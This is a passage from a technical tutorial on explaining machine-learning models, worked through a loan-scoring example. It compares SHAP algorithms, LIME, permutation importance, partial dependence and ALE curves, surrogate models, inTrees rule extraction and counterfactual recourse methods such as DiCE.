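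Janzing and colleagues have the better case for explaining a lender's refusals, because the lender has to report what its model did with the application, and a reason based on a feature the model ignores would be false. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise describes interventional values as the current recommendation for tree models on tabular data, with conditional values as a supplement when features have a structural relationship. A reviewer looking for discrimination by proxy should compute both. A large gap between them, like the contract's 0 and +0.083, shows that a feature carries information the model gets from other features. The reviewer can use such gaps to decide which features to investigate, though a gap does not prove unlawful discrimination.

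The analyst can also avoid part of the problem simply by treating salary and contract as one feature that is either known or hidden. The pair then gets +0.15 and the missed payment −0.25 under both value functions, which agree because the pair is independent of payment history. The explanation no longer separates salary from contract, but the data couldn't have separated them either.

### How the algorithms compute the values

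The exact method calculates v(S) for every set. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and with 100 background rows the model has to score about 105 million rows to explain one applicant. The alternatives either sample the sets or use the structure of the model:

| Algorithm | Models | Work for one prediction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Any | 2^d sets × background rows | Exact for that background |
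| Permutation | Any | Sampled orders × (d + 1) × background rows | Estimate |
| Kernel | Any | Sampled sets × background rows, plus a regression | Estimate |
| Interventional tree | Tree ensembles | Size of the trees × background rows | Exact for that background |
| Path-dependent tree | Tree ensembles | Leaves × depth², for each tree | Approximate conditional values |

The permutation algorithm reveals the features one at a time in a random order, records how much each changes the average score, and averages the results over several orders. For the refused applicant, a single order gives the missed payment either −0.2 or −0.3. Following each order with its reverse, a technique called antithetic sampling, gives exactly −0.25 after one pair. This method is exact when no interaction involves more than two features, and it usually reduces the error in other models. With 20 features and 100 background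 rows, ten such pairs of orders require 42,000 scores, compared with 105 million for the exact method.

*Kernel.* Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for any set S, the base value plus the numbers for the features in S comes as close as possible to v(S). A set of size |S| gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weights are largest for very small and very large sets. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the regression has to match them exactly. In the loan example, each of the other six sets has a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is +0.15, −0.25 and 0. It misses four of the six by 0.05, predicting 0.55 instead of 0.6 when only salary is known, for instance. No sum of separate contributions could match all of them, because salary and payment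 history interact.

Chen, Covert and colleagues compared the sampling methods on XGBoost models with 100 trees, checking their estimates against exact values from the tree algorithm. Kernel SHAP with antithetic sampling reached the right answer fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, adaptive methods, which take more samples for the features whose contributions vary most, did better. The researchers suspected this was because many of the features hardly mattered. When they tested this by adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset, the adaptive methods' performance worsened least. The benchmark used only one case and one reference row per dataset, so it is more useful for choosing which kinds of methods to try than for deciding how many samples a lender needs.

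The *interventional tree* algorithm compares the applicant with one background person at a time and finds which leaves of the tree a mixture of their feature values could reach. Suppose a tree splits on salary and then on payment history, and the background person has a lower salary and no missed payment. A mixture reaches the leaf with a score of 0.9 only if it combines the applicant's salary with the background person's payment history.

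In general, suppose a path to a leaf needs a features from the applicant and b from the background person. Each of the applicant's features then gets (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! times the leaf's score. Each feature that has to come from the other person loses a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times the score. For this pair, the calculation is:

| Leaf score | Salary from | Payment history from | Salary's share | Payment history's share |
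| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Applicant | Other person | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | Other person | Applicant | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.3 | Applicant | Applicant | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.3 | Other person | Other person | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | | | +0.40 | −0.40 |

The totals match the earlier comparison with this person, but the algorithm computes them without listing the sets of features. It visits each leaf once, however many features the model has, and then averages over the background data.

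The *path-dependent tree* version doesn't need background rows. When it reaches a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Chen, Covert and colleagues classify the result as a biased estimate of conditional values. If P always equals H and the tree never splits on the contract, this version assigns the contract zero, while the true conditional value is +0.083. An analyst looking for proxies therefore can't rely on this version.

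*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of the tree algorithm default to interventional values. These require background data, so an analyst who supplies none can get only path-dependent values. SHAP's developers also reworked this setting in version 0.47.0. Passing the background data and naming the option in the code is safer than relying on the default.

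### LIME

On tabular data, LIME builds its local surrogate model in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Get the opaque model's score for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, often keeping only a few features.
5. Report the slopes as the attributions.

The loan example has only eight possible copies, including the original, so LIME could use all of them. Suppose each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by w. The original has a weight of 1, a copy with one change has w, and one with two changes has w². The slope for salary (H) is then 0.2 + 0.4w/(1 + w), and the slope for having no missed payment (N) is 0.2 + 0.4/(1 + w):

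| Weight per change, w | Salary slope | No-missed-payment slope | Linear model's score for the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.316 |
| Close to 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.300 |

The contract's slope is always zero. With w = 1, distance doesn't matter, and the slopes are the average effects over the whole population, which make salary and payment history look equally important. As w falls, the slopes approach the effects of changing one fact about this applicant. All of these are exact fits to the same model, so the differences come only from the choice of w.

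For the refused applicant, the small values of w are more useful, because a linear model that gives a score of 0.4 when the real score is 0.3 describes this case poorly. But with a small w, only a few copies have much influence on the fit, which can make the slopes unreliable when the copies are sampled. An analyst should check how well the linear model reproduces the original score before reading its slopes.

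The slopes aren't directly comparable with Shapley values either. In the linear model, a slope of 0.52 means that clearing the missed payment would add 0.52 to the score. The Shapley value of −0.25 is the missed payment's share of the distance from the mean. Kernel SHAP also uses a weighted linear fit, but with weights and constraints that make its results Shapley values.

Real models have too many possible copies to list, so LIME samples them. Sarpong and Commey identify the sampling distribution as a source of instability in both LIME and Kernel SHAP. In the loan example, with w = 1 and m randomly drawn copies, each slope, including the contract's, has a standard error of about 0.2/√m. With 100 copies the error is 0.02, so the contract typically gets a small positive or negative slope even though it has no influence. With 20 copies the error is about 0.045, so one run could easily rank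 salary clearly above payment history and the next could do the opposite, although their true slopes at w = 1 are equal. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes about 1,600 copies.

Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. A better test is to run LIME with several seeds and report how much the slopes vary. The analyst should also change the distance setting, because more samples can't reduce the difference between 0.28 and 0.40.

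### Interactions

Interaction values report separately what Shapley values split between features, much as an EBM's pair table does. For salary and payment history, the calculation compares the effect of knowing both with the sum of their separate effects:

v(salary, payment) − v(salary) − v(payment) + v(none) = 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −0.1

The contract doesn't change this number, so −0.1 is the interaction value of the pair. It matches the EBM's pair term for this applicant.

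The interaction value is negative, even though the formula contains +0.4HN, because it is relative to the average applicant. A higher salary usually brings a chance of the large bonus for meeting both conditions, but this applicant's missed payment rules that out. With approved applicants as the background, the interaction value is 0, so interactions depend on the background just as single attributions do.

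The shapiq package computes interaction values for pairs and larger groups of features, which matter most when a model multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that returns the product of several independent features, each with a mean of zero. Every feature gets the same Shapley value, even if one is far larger than the others, because the average score stays at zero until the last feature is known. Interaction values would assign the whole score to the group rather than to any single feature.

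The main drawback of interaction values is the amount of output. Thirty features have 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Packages can also store the same result differently, either as a single −0.1 for the pair or as −0.05 in each of two cells, so analysts should check the format before adding up the values.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, think that interactions are only part of the problem. According to their earlier work, SHAP values can be uninformative about complex models even without interactions, because a small change in the case may produce very different values. They propose adding a card to each explanation. For SHAP, the card would include several explanations to show how stable the values are, information on whether the values connect to the prediction, and the conclusions that the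 explanation supports. The provider would do this work, since it can query the model and a refused applicant can't.

### Settings to record

An attribution without its settings is hard to reproduce or interpret. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Most of it also suits a lender's records, with the software version added:

| Setting | Entry for the refused applicant |
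| --- | --- |
| Model and output | Loan formula; the score itself, not log-odds |
| Features and grouping | Salary, payment history and contract, each on its own |
| Background data | All eight kinds of applicant, saved with the explanation |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Algorithm | Exact, all eight sets of features |
| Sampling | None; otherwise the number of samples, the seed and the standard errors |
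| Known weaknesses | Interaction of −0.1 between salary and payment history |
| Software | SHAP 0.52.0 |

For LIME, the distance setting and the method of generating copies take the place of the value function. The library version matters because developers keep correcting the calculations. For example, SHAP 0.51.0 fixed path-dependent values that came out as "not a number" with small backgrounds, and SHAP 0.52.0 corrected how the permutation method calculates its limit on model evaluations.

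### Choosing a method

The lender should choose the background applicants first, because changing them in the loan example moved the missed payment's value from −0.25 to −0.6. Approved applicants are a sensible background for explaining a refusal, and all applicants are a sensible one for explaining an unusual score to a developer. If approved applicants vary a lot, the lender could narrow the background to those with similar loans.

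The type of model then largely determines the algorithm. For XGBoost, interventional tree SHAP gives exact values for the chosen background. For other models, the exact method is practical up to about ten features. With more features, kernel or permutation SHAP with antithetic sampling is a good starting point. The analyst should keep adding samples until the standard errors are small compared with the differences being reported. With hundreds of features, an adaptive method may be faster.

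If some features are strongly correlated, the lender should consider grouping them, and a reviewer concerned about proxies should add conditional Shapley values from shapr. Shapr's Python wrapper can export its results to SHAP, so both sets of values can be plotted in the same kind of chart. If the features interact strongly, the developers and reviewers should get interaction values, while a plain statement of how much the missed payment hurt the application may be more useful to the applicant.

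LIME is of little use to a lender with a tree model, since the tree algorithm is exact and doesn't depend on a distance setting. For other tabular models, Sarpong and Commey consider LIME competitive with Kernel SHAP. It suits a reader who wants to know roughly how the score responds to small changes, as long as the slopes stay similar across seeds and reasonable distance settings. If they don't, the analyst should test the few changes that matter directly on the model.

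## Describing the model's overall behaviour

SHAP values can also rank the features of a whole model. In the loan example, averaging their absolute values over the population gives 0.2 for salary, 0.2 for payment history and 0 for the contract. These averages measure how far each feature moves the score, but not whether it improves the model's predictions, which permutation importance is meant to measure.

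### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases:

1. Measure the model's error on cases with known outcomes.
2. Shuffle one column and leave the others as they are.
3. Measure the error again and record the increase.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, average the increases, and move on to the next feature.

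The loan example has no recorded outcomes, so suppose the scores themselves are the true values and the model starts with an error of zero. Shuffling salary changes H for half the applicants on average. Their scores move by 0.2 if they have a missed payment and by 0.6 if they don't, so the mean squared error rises to

½ × (0.2² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.1

Shuffling payment history also raises the error by 0.1, and shuffling the contract does not change it. The increases would be the same if the outcomes were repayments and the scores were correct probabilities of repayment. The error would then start at 0.15 and rise to 0.25 when salary is shuffled.

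Here permutation importance and the SHAP averages rank the features identically, but they can disagree. Suppose a faulty version of the model adds 0.1 for a permanent contract and subtracts 0.1 without one, while the true values stay the same. The contract's mean absolute SHAP value is now 0.1, but its permutation importance is still 0 because every prediction is off by 0.1 both before and after shuffling, which leaves the squared error at 0.01. A developer deciding which columns to keep needs the permutation result, while a reviewer checking whether the contract influences anybody's score needs the SHAP result.

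In scikit-learn, the function is `permutation_importance`. Its `scoring` argument sets the measure of error, and with it the size of the numbers. These are all results of shuffling salary in the loan example:

| Measure | Before | After | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of decisions correct | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| R² (share of variance explained) | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11 |

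If the analyst leaves `scoring` unset, scikit-learn normally uses accuracy for a classifier and R² for a model that predicts a number.

The number of repeats also matters, because a single shuffle of the eight kinds of applicant can give salary any importance from 0, if every applicant's value stays the same, to 0.2, if every value changes. The function returns the standard deviation across repeats, and a ranking that depends on differences smaller than this is unreliable. The analyst should also use cases the model hasn't seen, because an overfitted model has fitted noise in its training data, and shuffling a useless feature can raise its error on that data.

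Duplicate columns make a feature look less important than it is. If the model relies equally on two copies of payment history, shuffling one copy changes the score only half as much, so each copy gets an importance of 0.025 and the two together appear half as important as salary. Shuffling both columns together fixes this, and DALEX allows it through the `variable_groups` argument of `model_parts`.

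Permutation importance is fairly easy for beginners. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, half of them novices, a tool that needs no programming. All 20 completed the permutation importance task, 18 completed one on partial dependence, and 16 completed one on Kernel SHAP. With so few people, the differences could be due to chance.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

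After finding out which features matter, the analyst can plot how the score changes with each one. As in Jane's story, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve varies the feature for one applicant, and a partial dependence curve averages these curves over everybody. For salary in the loan example, the "curves" have two points each:

| Applicants | Score at lower salary | Score at higher salary | Effect |
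| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a missed payment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Without a missed payment | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No applicant has an effect of 0.4. The lender refuses half of the applicants with a salary above £20,000, but somebody who saw only the partial dependence curve might conclude that such a salary is enough to get a loan, because the average score at the higher salary, 0.6, is above the approval threshold of 0.5.

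In scikit-learn, `PartialDependenceDisplay.from_estimator` draws partial dependence plots. Setting `kind="both"` adds the individual curves behind the average, which should be standard practice for a lender. The average describes everybody if the curves are parallel, but different slopes indicate that the feature interacts with another. The `centered` option starts every curve at zero, which makes them easier to compare. The analyst can also colour the curves by a second feature, such as payment history, to see whether it explains the different slopes.

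Interactions also determine how many applicants we need to estimate the average effect. The salary effect varies between 0.2 and 0.6, so an estimate from 100 random applicants has a standard error of 0.02. The contract has no effect for any applicant, so one applicant would be enough.

### Impossible applicants

Like interventional SHAP values, shuffling and partial dependence create combinations of features that no real applicant has. In the earlier case, salary and contract always match, but the model would subtract 0.2 from anyone with a higher salary and no permanent contract. Partial dependence includes that combination, so the average effect of salary falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

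Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how correlation between features affects permutation importance. They generated data from a linear formula with ten features and known coefficients, then trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases. The first five features had the same coefficient, so they should have tied. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for every model. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. The ranking for the linear models was still correct.

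A smaller experiment shows the cause. The outcome depended on one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature was highly correlated with it. Where there was data, the forest's predictions correctly followed the first feature. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, its predictions depended on both. Shuffling moves many cases into those regions, so the irrelevant feature appeared to matter. Neural networks' predictions in those regions instead varied widely from one training run to the next.

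Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that avoid these regions. In conditional permutation, the analyst draws a feature's new values only from those plausible given the other features. Alternatively, the analyst can remove or shuffle the feature and retrain the model. In their simulation, these measures ranked the features in the same order. In real hourly bike rental data, temperature looked important under the standard measure for random forests but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining, probably because other columns, such as the season, contain much of the same information.

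*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer version of the ten-feature test, with a different result for neural networks. Ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of the two correlated features in random forests, but in neural networks and linear models their importance was about the same as when they were independent. The paper still counts this as an error because it measures the information that a feature adds to the others, and by that standard the true importance of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033.

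This is partly a disagreement about what importance means. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider understating a feature the model relies on just as serious as querying the model in empty regions. If salary and contract always match, conditional permutation gives salary an importance of 0, even though the loan formula uses salary and ignores the contract. This happens because the contract reveals the salary, so shuffling never changes its value. Retraining without salary would also give 0, since the new model could use the contract instead. The conditional result is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting salaries, but it would be misleading in a description of what the deployed model uses, for much the same reason as conditional SHAP values.

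Ordinary shuffling is therefore the better choice for describing a deployed model, as long as its predictions for the shuffled cases are reasonable. They can be very unreasonable, as Borgonovo and colleagues found when they fitted a regression with interactions to Boston house prices. The importance of one zoning variable was about 220 with ordinary shuffling but 0.72 when they kept the shuffled values realistic. SHAP had the same problem. It gave a tax variable a value of 448 for a house with a predicted value of 6.0, because the calculation included an imaginary version of the house with a predicted value of about −1,000.

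An analyst can catch failures like this by plotting the model's predictions before and after shuffling and looking for values far outside the normal range. This check doesn't work for random forests, because their predictions are averages of past outcomes and never leave the normal range.

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) proposes a test for unreliable feature importances in forests. The test adds a column of random numbers before training, then measures how far each shuffled case is from the training cases that the forest uses to predict it. If shuffling a feature produces much larger distances than shuffling the random column, the feature's importance is suspect. In a simulation with two correlated features and six independent ones, the test clearly flagged only the correlated pair. It becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, and because of the extra column, the tested forest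 is similar but not identical to the deployed one. Foote and Krizanc use the test to decide whether to run conditional importance, which is slow on large datasets and is available in the R package permimp.

### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots replace the large changes behind partial dependence with small ones. Apley and Zhu introduced them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016). The calculation has three steps:

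1. Divide the feature's range into intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, calculate the difference between the model's predictions at the interval's upper and lower ends, and average these differences.
3. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

Suppose the lender records salary in pounds, and one interval runs from £18,000 to £22,000. Three quarters of the applicants in it have a missed payment, compared with half of all applicants. Raising the salary of everyone in the interval from £18,000 to £22,000 adds 0.2 to the score of those with a missed payment and 0.6 to the score of the rest, an average of 0.3. The other intervals don't contain the £20,000 threshold, so their averages are zero. The ALE curve is therefore flat except for a rise of 0.3, while the partial dependence curve rises by 0.4. The ALE figure describes the people near the threshold, so it is more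 useful for predicting what a typical pay rise would do.

The method needs only two predictions per case. With 10,000 applicants and 100 points on the curve, that makes 20,000 predictions, while partial dependence needs a million.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared the two kinds of curve with the true curves in simulations. One simulation had two interacting features with a correlation of 0.9. With 1,250 training cases, the mean squared errors for the first feature were:

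| Model | Partial dependence | ALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned XGBoost | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| Tuned additive model with pairwise interactions | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Heiß and colleagues judged each curve against its own true version, so the columns don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, the partial dependence error was far larger for XGBoost than for the additive model. The additive model's form suited the data, so it could make sensible predictions where there were few cases. A lender with XGBoost and correlated features should use ALE.

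Analysts disagree about whether to draw these curves from training data or held-out data. In the small problems that Heiß and colleagues simulated, using training data introduced hardly any bias, even when the model overfitted, and the larger number of cases reduced the error. For ALE with the tuned XGBoost model, the error was 0.016 when they used all 1,250 training cases and 0.047 when they held back 250 of those cases to draw the curve. The lender can therefore draw its curves from the training data, although it should measure permutation importance on held-out data.

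The main setting is the number of intervals. Wide intervals bring back unrealistic combinations, but narrow ones contain too few cases. Intervals with equal numbers of cases are safer than intervals of equal width, because there are few high salaries. In R, the function is `FeatureEffect` in the iml package, with `method = "ale"` and the number of intervals in `grid.size`. Python users can choose between Alibi, subject to its licence, and PyALE. It is a sign of too few cases if the curve is jagged or changes shape when the analyst halves the number of intervals.

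ALE also depends on the feature having an order. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that most categorical features don't have one, so partial dependence remains the simpler choice for the type of contract. An ALE curve is still an average, so the rise of 0.3 hides the same difference between 0.2 and 0.6. The analyst should therefore also look at some ICE curves, ignoring the parts that cover unrealistic salaries.

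### Global surrogates

While a curve describes one feature at a time, a global surrogate is a simple model that approximates the opaque model over the whole population. To build one, the analyst collects the opaque model's predictions for a large set of cases and trains a linear model or small decision tree on those predictions instead of the real outcomes. The analyst then measures how closely the two models agree on new cases.

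The best linear surrogate for the loan model is

0.4H + 0.4N

The surrogate matches what the explainable boosting machine computed before it had its pair table. It therefore also reproduces every decision and explains 89% of the variance in the scores, but gets every score wrong by 0.1. For the refused applicant, clearing the missed payment raises the surrogate's score by 0.4, when the true increase is 0.6. For somebody with a lower salary and a missed payment, the surrogate shows twice the true benefit of earning more. A surrogate can therefore agree closely with the model overall and still get individual effects wrong.

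A plot of the surrogate's errors would reveal the missing interaction. The analyst could then switch to a surrogate called SLIM, which fits a separate linear model in each branch of a small tree. One split on payment history would be enough to reproduce the loan model exactly:

- With a missed payment, the score is 0.1 + 0.2H.
- Without one, it is 0.3 + 0.6H.

Belle and Papantonis note that analysts usually judge this kind of simplification by comparing the accuracy of the two models. This is a weak test, because two models that each classify 75% of applicants correctly can disagree on half of them if they misclassify different people. The analyst should compare the two models' predictions directly.

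Two models can make identical predictions from different features. If salary and contract always match, 0.4P + 0.4N fits the loan model as well as 0.4H + 0.4N does, but a reader of the first formula would wrongly conclude that the model uses the contract. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) found that this is a problem in practice. They compared 12 methods of simplifying random forests on 67 real datasets and in 11 simulations, and no method was best for every purpose. SLIM was the best general choice for predicting numbers. For classification, inTrees did best overall on the real datasets, but another method came closest to the forest's actual use of features in the simulations.

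In Python, an analyst can build a surrogate by training scikit-learn's `DecisionTreeRegressor` to reproduce the opaque model's predictions. The iml package has a ready-made `TreeSurrogate`. The important setting in both is the maximum depth. A tree with a single split would explain only 44% of the variance in the loan scores, and whether it split on salary or payment history would be arbitrary. Retraining the surrogate on several random samples helps reveal such arbitrary splits, because the tree will split on different features each time.

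### Rules from a tree ensemble

inTrees, the method Jane used for her random forest, takes its rules from the ensemble's own trees. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, treats each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a rule and measures three things:

- *Frequency* is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions.
- *Error* is the share of those cases for which the rule gives the wrong outcome.
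- *Length* is the number of conditions.

In the loan example, the rule "if salary is above £20,000 and no payment was missed, approve" has a frequency of 25%, an error of 0 and a length of 2. Unlike an anchor, it doesn't start from a particular applicant.

Rules extracted from trees often contain unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree also splits on the contract, and one of its paths gives the rule "salary above £20,000, no missed payment and permanent contract, so approve". inTrees removes one condition at a time, starting with the last, and checks how much the error grows. Without the contract condition, the error stays at 0 and the frequency doubles from 12.5% to 25%, so inTrees drops that condition. Without the payment condition, the rule would approve everybody with a salary above £20,000 and be wrong about half of them, so inTrees keeps it. Removing the salary condition would also increase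 the error, so inTrees keeps that too.

Deng usually keeps a condition if removing it would increase the rule's error by at least 5% in relative terms. When a rule starts with no errors, a single mistake is an enormous relative increase, so a condition that handles one odd record can be kept. Rules with many oddly specific conditions are a sign of this. Measuring the error on held-out cases or using the absolute increase would remove more of these conditions.

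The last step builds an ordered list. inTrees repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error, preferring higher frequency and then shorter length in a tie, and sets aside the cases it covers. For the loan example, this could produce:

1. If the salary is £20,000 or less, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if there is a missed payment, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The approval rule is now "otherwise, approve", which is correct only for applicants the first two rules don't cover. Anyone who quotes one line of such a list has to include the conditions from the lines above it.

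The most serious weakness is that inTrees normally calculates errors from the recorded outcomes rather than the ensemble's predictions. If the loan scores are correct probabilities of repayment, 10% of approved applicants will fail to repay. The approval rule would then have an error of 10%, although it describes the lender's decisions perfectly. A rule can also fit the outcomes well but contradict the model. Giving inTrees the model's decisions as the outcomes fixes this, because the error then measures how faithfully the rule describes the model.

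Deng's R package, also called inTrees, has a function for each step: `extractRules`, `getRuleMetric`, `pruneRule` and `buildLearner`. The analyst can limit how deep into each tree the extraction goes, which keeps the rules short but loses interactions between many features. Deng also suggests discarding rules with a frequency below about 1%. In a population of 10,000 applicants, this would remove a rule that affects 90 people, and a broader rule that may be wrong for them would apply instead. A reviewer looking for unfair treatment of a small group should lower this threshold, then check the ordered list against the model's decisions for that group separately.

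## Finding what would change a decision, and which data shaped it

A counterfactual search shows the refused applicant what changes would lead the model to approve the loan, which a ranking of features or a list of the model's rules doesn't. Among the altered applications x′ that the model would approve, it looks for the one that minimises a distance d(x, x′) from the original application x.

In the loan example, we measure distance by the number of features that change. Of the refused applicant's three possible single changes, only clearing the missed payment leads to approval, raising the score from 0.3 to 0.9, so that change is the counterfactual.

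An applicant with neither a higher salary nor a clean payment record scores 0.1. Each of these facts has a Shapley value of −0.15, but fixing only one raises the score to 0.3, and the lender still refuses. The applicant has to change both, so advice based on just one of the negative attributions would lead to a second refusal. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) makes the same point about real models, where the most important feature may not be enough to flip a decision and may be something nobody can change.

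### The objective of Wachter and colleagues

With many features, or continuous ones, software can't list every possible change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turn the search into an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score the applicant wants, and λ sets how much reaching that score matters compared with staying close. In practice, the software solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For the refused applicant and a target of 1, the objective takes these values:

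| Change | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| Clear the missed payment | 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Clear it and give up the permanent contract | 0.9 | 2.01 | 2.03 |

At λ = 1, the best answer is to change nothing. At λ = 3, it is to clear the missed payment.

If the analyst sets the target to the approval threshold of 0.5, the search never finds the remedy of clearing the missed payment, however large λ gets. Clearing it raises the score to 0.9, which the squared term penalises for overshooting the target, so the loss is 0.16λ + 1, compared with 0.04λ for changing nothing.

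The choice of distance matters just as much. Wachter and colleagues suggest summing the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of its values from their median). Changes to features that vary a lot then add less to the total, and the search tends to alter only a few features. The formula fails for many yes/no features. If 80% of applicants have a permanent contract, that feature's deviation is 0, so the distance is undefined.

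Their own example shows how a poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic suggestions. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the suggested change for one student was to raise an earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that usually ends at 4. After they divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, the suggestion became a grade average of 2.9 and a much better exam result.

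For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network used race. But a model may still use a feature that a counterfactual leaves unchanged. For example, the refused applicant's counterfactual doesn't change salary, even though the loan model relies on it heavily.

### What DiCE and Alibi add

DiCE, the package that Mothilal and colleagues released with their paper, looks for several counterfactuals at once by minimising

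average decision loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

The decision loss falls to zero once the score is well past the threshold, at about 0.73 with the paper's formula, so it doesn't penalise a score of 0.9. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix built from the distances between the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance δ apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + δ)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they differ in one feature.

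Suppose the refused applicant asks for two options, each changed feature counts as a distance of 1, and the weights are those in the paper, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Two copies of "clear the missed payment" give a total of 0.5. Replacing one copy with "clear the missed payment and give up your permanent contract" gives a distance penalty of 0.75 minus a diversity reward of 0.75, for a total of 0. DiCE minimizes this total, so it ranks the new pair above the two copies, even though giving up the contract is unnecessary and makes the second option useless. An analyst should undo the changes in a counterfactual one at a time to check that each is necessary. DiCE has a similar step for small changes to continuous features.

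Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets covering income, credit and bail. Close to 100% of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when it had to produce ten. Restarting an ordinary search from random points did worse, and on the bail data most of its ten counterfactuals were duplicates or didn't change the decision. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original case, because no method can maximise both diversity and closeness.

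Some of the counterfactuals were useless as advice. In one, a defendant would have been granted bail if they had been white, and in others, a person would have earned more if they had been married. DiCE therefore lets the analyst list the features that may change and set a range for each. A lender, for example, should fix age and sex and cap the increase in salary. A bias reviewer should run the search again without these limits, because the reviewer needs to see any counterfactual that changes someone's race.

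The paper's search follows gradients, so it doesn't work on XGBoost. The package also has random, genetic and nearest-neighbour searches that only query the model, so the lender would use one of these.

Alibi puts more emphasis on plausibility. Seldon lists four counterfactual methods for it. The basic one follows Wachter and colleagues and accepts only numerical features and images. The prototype method also accepts categories, and it pulls the search towards a typical case of the desired class, which makes odd combinations less likely. The reinforcement learning method trains a second model to produce the counterfactuals, and lets the analyst hold features fixed. Training takes time, but each counterfactual is fast to produce afterwards, so the method suits a lender with thousands of refusals a day but is excessive for one with a few complaints a month.

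### Improving the score without improving the borrower

A counterfactual describes a change to the model's input that the applicant would have to make in real life. A missed payment may stay on a credit file for years, so an applicant told to clear it might have to wait. The DiCE paper suggests removing counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one that gives a person a higher degree and a lower age.

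A harder problem is that advice can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome the model is meant to predict. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A degree makes a candidate better qualified, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and a candidate can fake it with a tool that makes daily contributions. If many candidates do this, the next version of the model will learn to ignore GitHub, and those who followed the advice will be rejected anyway.

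The loan scores show how this could happen. Suppose they are correct probabilities of repayment, and some refused applicants with higher salaries pay a firm to tidy up their credit files. They now look like the group that repays 90% of the time, but they still repay only 30% of the time. If there are r of them for every original member of that group, the retrained model will give the combined group a score of

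(0.9 + 0.3r) / (1 + r)

With equal numbers of newcomers and original members, the score falls to 0.6 and everybody still gets a loan. With more than two newcomers for each original member, it falls below 0.5 and the lender refuses the whole group, including people who never missed a payment.

König and colleagues compared three kinds of advice. An ordinary counterfactual is the nearest input that gets a better decision. Causal recourse is the easiest action that leads to a better decision, given how features affect one another. Improvement-focused recourse is the easiest action that makes the applicant likely to be qualified. In their experiments, the first two often stopped working after the model was refitted, because they changed signs of qualification rather than qualification itself, while improvement-focused recourse stayed valid in a wide range of settings. It requires at least a diagram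 of what causes what, which most lenders don't have. A lender without one can still leave out of its advice any feature that an applicant could improve without becoming a better risk.

### Several valid answers

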